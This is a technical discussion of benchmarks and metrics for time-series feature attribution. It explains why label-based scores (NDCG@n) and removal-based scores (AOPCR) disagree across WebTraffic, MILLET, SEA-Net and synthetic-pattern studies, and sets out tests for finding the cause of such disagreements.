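Before WebTraffic, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) introduced a synthetic benchmark for series with many channels, such as simultaneous readings from several sensors. It contains 70 datasets, and each series has 50 channels and 50 time steps, or 2,500 values. One of seven random processes generates the background. Ismail and colleagues created the classes by adding 1 to a chosen block of values in one class and subtracting 1 from it in the other. The block can be large or small, can change position between series, and can cover only a few channels or only a few time steps.

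One study tested ten attribution methods on four network architectures and reported results for models with more than 95% accuracy. The methods often found the right time steps but gave high scores to almost every channel within them. Labels for time steps alone would hide this error. Suppose that 10 channels are informative at 10 time steps, and an attribution highlights all 50 channels at those steps. Its choice of time steps is perfect, but only 100 of the 500 highlighted values are informative.

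The labels for both channel and time also led to a partial remedy. Ismail and colleagues first mask each time step and measure how much the attribution changes. For the steps that change it most, they then mask one channel at a time, and they multiply the two results to score each value. This procedure substantially improved the attributions of various methods. WebTraffic has a single channel, so it cannot reveal this kind of error.

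Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not need every informative value. In their simplest datasets, where the background is independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, a single informative value is enough to classify 84% of the series correctly, and the average of three is enough for 96%. A model could therefore pass the 95% mark using only three values from a block of a hundred, and a faithful attribution would then miss most of the labelled values.

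Architecture had the largest effect on how well attributions matched the labels, while the attribution methods did not differ clearly. Ismail and colleagues note that some architectures use more of the available information than others. If so, a label-based score partly measures how much of that information the network uses, and a low score does not necessarily count against the attribution method.

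### Making labels a better test

Despite these objections, labels can still help identify attributions that are badly wrong. In WebTraffic, only the inserted pattern depends on the class, so a model that is right 94% of the time must respond to that pattern in some way. If an attribution for such a model puts all its top points far from the pattern's window, it is probably wrong, although the model may use some of those points for comparison. The labels are much less reliable for choosing between an attribution that covers the whole window and one that marks only its edges.

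An evaluator can also check whether the model depends on the labelled points. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for graph explanations, cautions that this dependence is not always clear. WebTraffic's generator makes a good check possible because it produces the complete background before it inserts a pattern. An evaluator who saves that background can use it as an ideal fill value. Restoring the whole window turns a Cutoff series into the None series it would otherwise have been, so the prediction should change. Restoring only the middle tests whether the model depends on the middle, although it leaves two short cutoffs in place of one long one.

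*GInX-Eval* (2023) describes a similar check for graphs. Removing the labelled edges reduced the model's performance considerably, while removing unlabelled edges did not affect it. But on all but one dataset, removing random edges reduced performance about as much as removing the labelled ones, partly because some of the random edges were labelled. A drop in performance is therefore weak evidence for the labels unless it clearly exceeds the drop from removing a random selection of the same size.

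*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* proposes adapting the labels to the model by searching for the smallest motif that reliably leads a particular network to predict the class, then using that motif as the ground truth. For a Cutoff series, the motif might be only the two edges. Such labels describe the model much better, but finding them requires running the model on many altered inputs, which NDCG@n otherwise doesn't require.

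The remaining option is to design data with only one usable cue. A single tall spike at a random position comes close, because a model that detects it has to use that point, even if it also compares it with the neighbours. Zhou and Shah applied the same principle to text by planting words in data whose labels were otherwise random. With such data, an attribution that misses the cue is almost certainly unfaithful. But the test is easier than most real tasks. An attribution method that finds one isolated spike may still fail when the evidence is spread over two days of traffic or lies in the order of the values.

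## When the two metrics disagree

On the ten-point series, ordering A (4, 7, 1, 2, 3) scores higher than ordering B (5, 6, 4, 7, 1) on AOPCR, 2.4 to 0.8, but lower on NDCG@4, 0.637 to 1. The model uses only the edges of the plateau, points 4 and 7, while the dataset labels all four plateau points. A scores higher on AOPCR because it ranks the two edge points first. B has the higher NDCG@4 because its first four points are the labelled ones.

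The metrics can agree even on this model, since an ordering that starts 4, 7, 5, 6 gets the highest possible score on both. But with a zero reference, points 5 and 6 have attribution scores of zero, so they would follow 4 and 7 only if ties happened to be broken in their favour. With a trained network, a disagreement is harder to interpret because nobody knows in advance which labelled points the network uses.

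### MILLET's scores on WebTraffic

Early and colleagues published the first WebTraffic results for both metrics in 2023. The table shows their scores for InceptionTime, the most accurate of their three networks. The MILLET rows differ in how the network combines its time points. Instance pooling uses no attention weights. Additive pooling applies them to the vector from which the network computes each class score, one step earlier than conjunctive pooling does.

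| Attribution | AOPCR | NDCG@n |
|---|---|---|
| Class activation mapping | 12.470 | 0.707 |
| MILLET, instance pooling | 13.192 | 0.704 |
| MILLET, conjunctive pooling | 11.100 | 0.694 |
| MILLET, additive pooling | 10.274 | 0.684 |
| MILLET, attention weights only | −1.597 | 0.420 |
| SHAP, best of four models | −4.020 | 0.259 |

Conjunctive pooling, the variant the paper proposes, scored below class activation mapping on both metrics. This is easy to miss because the single MILLET row in the paper's main table takes the best variant for each metric separately. On InceptionTime, both numbers come from instance pooling. On the simpler FCN network, the AOPCR of 14.522 comes from additive pooling and the NDCG@n of 0.540 from instance pooling. Additive pooling's NDCG@n was 0.532, the same as class activation mapping's, and instance pooling's AOPCR was 12.841, barely above class activation mapping's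 12.780.

The same selection affects the averages over all three networks. The MILLET row averages 0.612 on NDCG@n, compared with 0.607 for class activation mapping. Instance pooling alone averages 0.609 and additive pooling 0.602.

Near the top of the table, the two metrics give opposite orders only for class activation mapping and instance pooling, and this difference may be noise. Instance pooling scores 6% higher on AOPCR but 0.003 lower on NDCG@n. When Rehman and Mondal trained MILLET twice with its original recipe, the standard deviations were 1.208 for AOPCR and 0.019 for NDCG@n. Early and colleagues' scores should vary less because they come from ensembles of five networks, but retraining could still reverse either difference.

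### How SHAP can be worse than random and better than chance

SHAP's scores are too far apart for noise between training runs to explain. Its AOPCR on InceptionTime is strongly negative, while its NDCG@n of 0.259 is well above the chance level of about 0.14. (If Early and colleagues gave the series without a pattern a score of 1, the chance level would be 0.23, and SHAP would barely exceed it.)

The ten-point series shows how this combination can arise. An ordering that starts 5, 6, 1, 2, 9 has two labelled points among its first four and an NDCG@4 of 0.637, the same as A. But the model uses none of these five points, so removing them never changes the logit, and the ordering's AOPCR is −1.2.

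The metrics also cover different parts of the ordering. For a WebTraffic pattern of average length, NDCG@n covers only the first 162 places. An ordering can do slightly better than chance there and then list hundreds of points whose removal raises the logit. The attention weights have a related problem because they are the same for every class, so some of the highest-ranked points may be evidence against the class in question.

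Early and colleagues attribute SHAP's scores to sampling too few subsets, which can explain only part of the results. They drew 500 random subsets to estimate 1,008 scores. A more careful scheme starts with the subsets that contain a single point and those that leave out a single point, which alone would have taken 2,016 runs. Sparse sampling could well explain an NDCG@n near chance. It explains the AOPCR results less well, because SHAP used the same number of samples on every network but scored between 0.9 and 2.0 for the four FCN models and far below zero for the four InceptionTime models. Its NDCG@n ranged only from 0.246 to 0.283 across the same eight models.

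Repeating the removal test with SHAP's ordering reversed would narrow down the cause. A clearly positive score would mean SHAP's attributions contained useful information but had the wrong sign. If the reversed ordering also scored below zero, random removal would disrupt InceptionTime more than removal in either order.

### Does sparsity explain the difference?

Early and colleagues attribute the metrics' disagreement over class activation mapping and MILLET to sparsity. MILLET's attributions highlight fewer points. They say this helps AOPCR because the prediction collapses after fewer removals, but hurts NDCG@n because the attributions miss part of the labelled window, such as the middle of the Cutoff window.

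The second half of this is sound for a model that reads only the edges of a pattern, as A's score of 0.637 shows. The first half needs qualifying, because both metrics use only the order of the points, so sparsity cannot affect them directly. How quickly a prediction can collapse depends on how many points the model relies on, and this may differ between class activation mapping and MILLET because they explain separately trained networks.

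Comparing MILLET's own variants gives a rough test of whether sparsity causes the disagreement. Additive pooling should generally produce sparser scores than instance pooling because attention weights lie between 0 and 1, although Early and colleagues do not measure this. If sparsity were the cause, additive pooling should have a higher AOPCR and a lower NDCG@n than instance pooling.

| Network | Instance pooling (AOPCR / NDCG@n) | Additive pooling (AOPCR / NDCG@n) |
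|---|---|---|
| FCN | 12.841 / 0.540 | 14.522 / 0.532 |
| ResNet | 23.090 / 0.584 | 24.880 / 0.589 |
| InceptionTime | 13.192 / 0.704 | 10.274 / 0.684 |

Only the FCN results fit the prediction. Additive pooling does better on both metrics with ResNet and worse on both with InceptionTime, the network for which the explanation was offered. The variants were also trained separately, so differences in logit scale may distort the AOPCR comparison.

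Rehman and Mondal provide a further counterexample to the idea that concentrated attributions score better on AOPCR. They plotted attributions from MILLET and SEA-Net for one series from each of four WebTraffic classes. SEA-Net's attributions were more concentrated, but MILLET had the higher AOPCR in three of the four cases, even after division by the starting logit. Four series are too few to settle the question.

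### SEA-Net and its baselines

Rehman and Mondal's October 2026 paper has a clearer conflict between the two metrics. They trained all the models in the next table with the same recipe, which removes the training differences that had multiplied MILLET's AOPCR by almost five. Values after ± are standard deviations over runs.

| Model | Runs | Accuracy | AOPCR | NDCG@n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Net, smallest version | 3 | 0.931 | 2.498 ± 0.149 | 0.765 ± 0.013 |
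| SEA-Net, gated version | 3 | 0.955 | 2.225 ± 0.107 | 0.750 ± 0.018 |
| MILLET (InceptionTime) | 4 | 0.888 | 2.457 ± 0.655 | 0.681 ± 0.013 |
| ResNet with MILLET's pooling | 1 | 0.772 | 2.952 | 0.554 |
| FCN with MILLET's pooling | 1 | 0.742 | 3.826 | 0.533 |

In this single run, FCN has the highest AOPCR and the lowest NDCG@n, but neither score looks like an accident. FCN also had the highest average AOPCR on the UCR archive among the 27 models that Rehman and Mondal trained with this recipe. Its NDCG@n is close to the 0.532 to 0.540 that Early and colleagues reported for FCN three years earlier. In both papers, NDCG@n ranks InceptionTime first, ResNet second and FCN last. The AOPCR order differs between the papers, with ResNet far ahead in the older results at scores above 20.

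FCN's low NDCG@n may be partly due to misclassification. Rehman and Mondal rank time points by their scores for the predicted class, and FCN misclassifies about a quarter of the series. AOPCR also uses the predicted class, so a wrong prediction does not lower it in the same way. Leaving the None class aside, if every misclassified series had scored at the chance level of 0.14, NDCG@n on correctly classified series would be 0.67 for FCN and 0.75 for MILLET, shrinking the gap between them from 0.15 to 0.08. This estimate is probably too generous to FCN, because Rehman and Mondal found that models sometimes mark the right window while predicting the wrong class.

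FCN's high AOPCR may be partly due to the scale of its logits, even under a shared recipe. Greater confidence is probably not the cause, since FCN has the lowest accuracy and the highest loss in the table. But AOPCR measures the logit of only one class, and that logit can fall a long way with little change in its margin over the other logits if they fall too.

Across Rehman and Mondal's larger set of 71 WebTraffic models, the correlation between AOPCR and NDCG@n is only about 0.27. Leaving out just FCN and ResNet raises it to 0.54. Nearly all the remaining models are variants of SEA-Net, which suggests that the metrics agree moderately well among similar networks but much less across different architectures.

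### Keeping only the strongest time points

SEA-Net's top-k pooling allows a more controlled comparison. It averages only the largest values for each class, whereas MILLET averages the evidence from all time points. Rehman and Mondal varied the fraction of points averaged and left the rest of the model and the training recipe unchanged.

| Fraction kept | Points kept | Accuracy | AOPCR | NDCG@n |
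|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51 | 0.888 | 2.288 | 0.715 |
| 0.10 | 101 | 0.888 | 2.409 | 0.755 |
| 0.25 | 252 | 0.940 | 2.648 | 0.733 |
| 0.50 | 504 | 0.882 | 3.114 | 0.732 |
| 1.00 | 1,008 | 0.908 | 2.436 | 0.722 |

AOPCR peaks at 0.50, where accuracy is lowest, and NDCG@n peaks at 0.10. Each row is a single run, so neither peak is certain. Two further runs at 0.10 gave AOPCR values of 2.708 and 2.378, and NDCG@n values of 0.783 and 0.758. The AOPCR at 0.50 lies well outside that range, but other models in the paper vary much more between runs.

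The AOPCR peak could also arise without any improvement in the ordering, because the fraction of time points the model averages changes how the logit responds to a removal. Suppose four of ten time points each contribute evidence of 5, the others contribute nothing, and removing a point sets its evidence to zero. If the model averages the top two values, the logit stays at 5 after one removal because another strong point replaces the one removed. If it averages the top four, the logit drops from 5 to 3.75, and if it averages all ten, from 2 to 1.5. The ordering, and therefore NDCG@n, is the same in all three cases, but the logit drops by 0, 1.25 or 0.5. The drop is largest when the number of points averaged matches the number that carry evidence.

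The results also suggest that sparser explanations do not necessarily have lower NDCG@n. Averaging a tenth of the points matched the labels better than averaging all of them. In Rehman and Mondal's matched pairs, replacing an average over all points with top-k pooling also raised NDCG@n, from 0.719 to 0.778 with one feature extractor and from 0.733 to 0.765 with another. AOPCR rose from 2.48 to 2.69 in the first pair but fell from 2.57 to 2.50 in the second.

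### A controlled comparison on synthetic series

Comparisons on WebTraffic usually involve different networks. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer and colleagues, June 2025) compares the two kinds of metric on the same attributions. Because the patterns were known, Baer and colleagues could check whether the differences between classes they had found on real datasets came from better attributions for one class.

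Each of the eight two-class datasets uses one of four patterns (level shift, pulse, sine wave or rising trend), and its classes differ in either the height or the length of that pattern. In the height datasets, the pattern lasts 60 of the 150 time points and has a height of 1 in class 0 and 2 in class 1. In the length datasets, the height is always 2, and the pattern lasts 30 points in class 0 and 60 in class 1. Each dataset has 1,000 training, 300 validation and 300 test series, split equally between the two classes.

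The researchers trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime on every dataset. Fifteen of the 16 networks classified at least 90% of the test series correctly. The exception, an InceptionTime trained to tell pulses apart by height, reached 72%. The researchers explained the predicted class for every test series with plain gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion.

Their metrics are close relatives of AOPCR and NDCG@n:

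- **Removal score:** the degradation score, calculated from probabilities. They overwrote one point at a time, with zeros or with random noise, and stopped after as many points as the pattern contains.
- **Label score:** the area under the curve of precision against recall. They rescaled it so that 0 is the chance level and 1 is a perfect match with the labelled window.

Averaged over networks and attribution methods, the label score was higher for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while the removal score was higher for class 0 in six. So the attributions usually did worse in the removal test on the class whose pattern they located better.

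Baer and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between the two scores for each series and averaged them by class. The averages ranged from −0.18, for sine waves of height 1, to 0.291, for the longer sine waves. Waves of height 2, in the same dataset as those of height 1, averaged 0.112, and the shorter waves averaged slightly below zero. Each series has only a few pairs of scores, from two networks, three attribution methods and two fills, so its correlation is very noisy. The averages are more reliable, and they show that which attribution matched the labels best was a poor guide to which did best under removal.

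### Where the contradiction comes from

The detailed results suggest that much of the contradiction between classes comes from one network. The table gives scores for the sine waves that differ in height, with zeros as the fill value.

| Network and method | Label score, class 0 | Label score, class 1 | Removal score, class 0 | Removal score, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, integrated gradients | 0.170 | 0.262 | 0.778 | −0.067 |
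| ResNet, occlusion | 0.308 | 0.681 | 0.561 | 0.231 |
| InceptionTime, integrated gradients | 0.256 | 0.645 | 0.537 | 0.415 |
| InceptionTime, occlusion | 0.219 | 0.681 | 0.417 | 0.428 |

On ResNet, integrated gradients did extremely well under removal for class 0 and worse than chance for class 1, although their label score was higher for class 1. On InceptionTime, the removal scores of the two classes are much closer. Outside this table, for sine waves and trends that differ in height and for pulses and sine waves that differ in length, InceptionTime's removal score was higher for class 1 in 21 of 24 comparisons across methods and fills, and the two metrics mostly agreed about which class had the better attributions. Averaging the two networks hides this agreement.

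A contradiction between classes also does not always change the choice of attribution method. For ResNet in the table, occlusion is ahead of integrated gradients on both metrics when the two classes are averaged, by 0.495 to 0.216 on the label score and by 0.396 to 0.356 on the removal score. The metrics rank the two methods differently only in class 0.

The fill value also had a large effect. For trends that differ in height, InceptionTime's integrated gradients had removal scores of 0.181 for class 0 and 0.331 for class 1 when the fill was noise. With zeros, the scores were −0.011 and 0.718. The model and attributions were the same in both cases, so the fill alone caused the much wider gap between the classes.

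Neither the zero fill nor the noise fill reproduces the background. In a standardised series, zero lies between the background and the pattern, so overwriting a level shift with zeros leaves 40% of its height if the shift is 60 points long and 20% if it is 30 points long. The noise fill has a standard deviation of 1, which matched the background before standardisation, but standardisation shrinks the background's standard deviation to 0.71 in a series with a 60-point shift of height 2.

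The labels may favour class 1 for a different reason. In the length datasets, each extra pattern point makes the longer class more likely. A faithful signed attribution for the shorter class might therefore rank some of the pattern's points low, which would reduce its label score. This can be only part of the explanation, because the label scores for class 0 are mostly positive.

Baer and colleagues conclude that removal scores may not show whether an attribution has located the class pattern. Their evidence supports this, but it does not show which metric describes the model better, because their label score rewards covering the whole window. They acknowledge that they tested only simple single-channel series, two networks and three general-purpose attribution methods. They also argue that the attributions really are better for some classes than for others, because both scores differ between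 classes. That is hard to accept as it stands, since the two scores usually disagree about which class has the better attributions.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

One attribution may score higher on AOPCR while another scores higher on NDCG@n. If the two attributions explain separately trained models, the evaluator should first retrain both models several times and check that the difference is larger than the variation between runs. The evaluator should also drop misclassified series, or at least use the same class for the attribution, the curve and the labels. If the metrics still disagree, there are four likely causes, each of which can be tested.

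| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Logit scale | Divide each model's AOPC by its AOPC for random orderings | The lead on AOPCR disappears |
| Fill value | Repeat the removal test with several fills | The lead disappears or reverses |
| Model ignores labelled points | Restore the background at the labelled points that the attribution left out of its top n | The output hardly changes |
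| Poor ordering | Restore the background at the same points | The output changes clearly |

Logit scale does not contribute to the conflict between A and B, because both orderings explain the same model. It may well explain FCN's high AOPCR, and dividing by the random baseline would test this with little extra work.

The fill value does not explain the conflict between A and B either, because A has the higher AOPCR whether the fill is zero, the series mean or the maximum. The fill does matter when A is compared with the ordering 3, 8, 4, 7, 1, which has a lower AOPCR than A with zeros but a higher one with the other two fills. The ordering's NDCG@4 is 0.363 with all three fills, so whether the two metrics agree about A and this ordering depends only on the fill.

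The same experiment tests for the last two causes. A leaves points 5 and 6 out of its first four places. Restoring the background there, by setting both points to 0, leaves the logit at 4, so the model doesn't use them and A's low NDCG@4 comes from the labels. An attribution that started 5, 6, 1, 2 would have left out points 4 and 7. Restoring the background there lowers the logit to 0, so that attribution would have missed points the model uses.

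B needs a slightly different check because it includes every labelled point. The evaluator can restore the background at B's first two points. This does not change the logit, so B's ordering is poor despite its perfect NDCG@4.

Duplicated evidence can make this experiment's result misleading. If a model's logit is the larger of x4 and x7, restoring only point 7 leaves the logit unchanged, although the model can use that point. The evaluator should therefore also keep the omitted points and restore the rest of the labelled window. In the larger-of-two model, keeping only point 7 still gives the full logit of 2, which reveals the duplicate. In the original ten-point model, keeping only points 5 and 6 gives a logit of 0, which confirms that the model does not use them.

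The experiment requires the series as it was before the pattern was added, so it works best on synthetic data. Baer and colleagues' generator adds the pattern to a noise series, and subtracting the pattern recovers the exact background. An evaluator would have to subtract it before standardisation and then reuse the original series' mean and standard deviation, because recalculating them from the restored series would shift every point. On the sine waves, the experiment could show whether ResNet ignores much of the labelled window in class 0 or whether integrated gradients rank it badly. Recorded data have no such background, so the evaluator has to use several fills instead and can separate these causes with less certainty.
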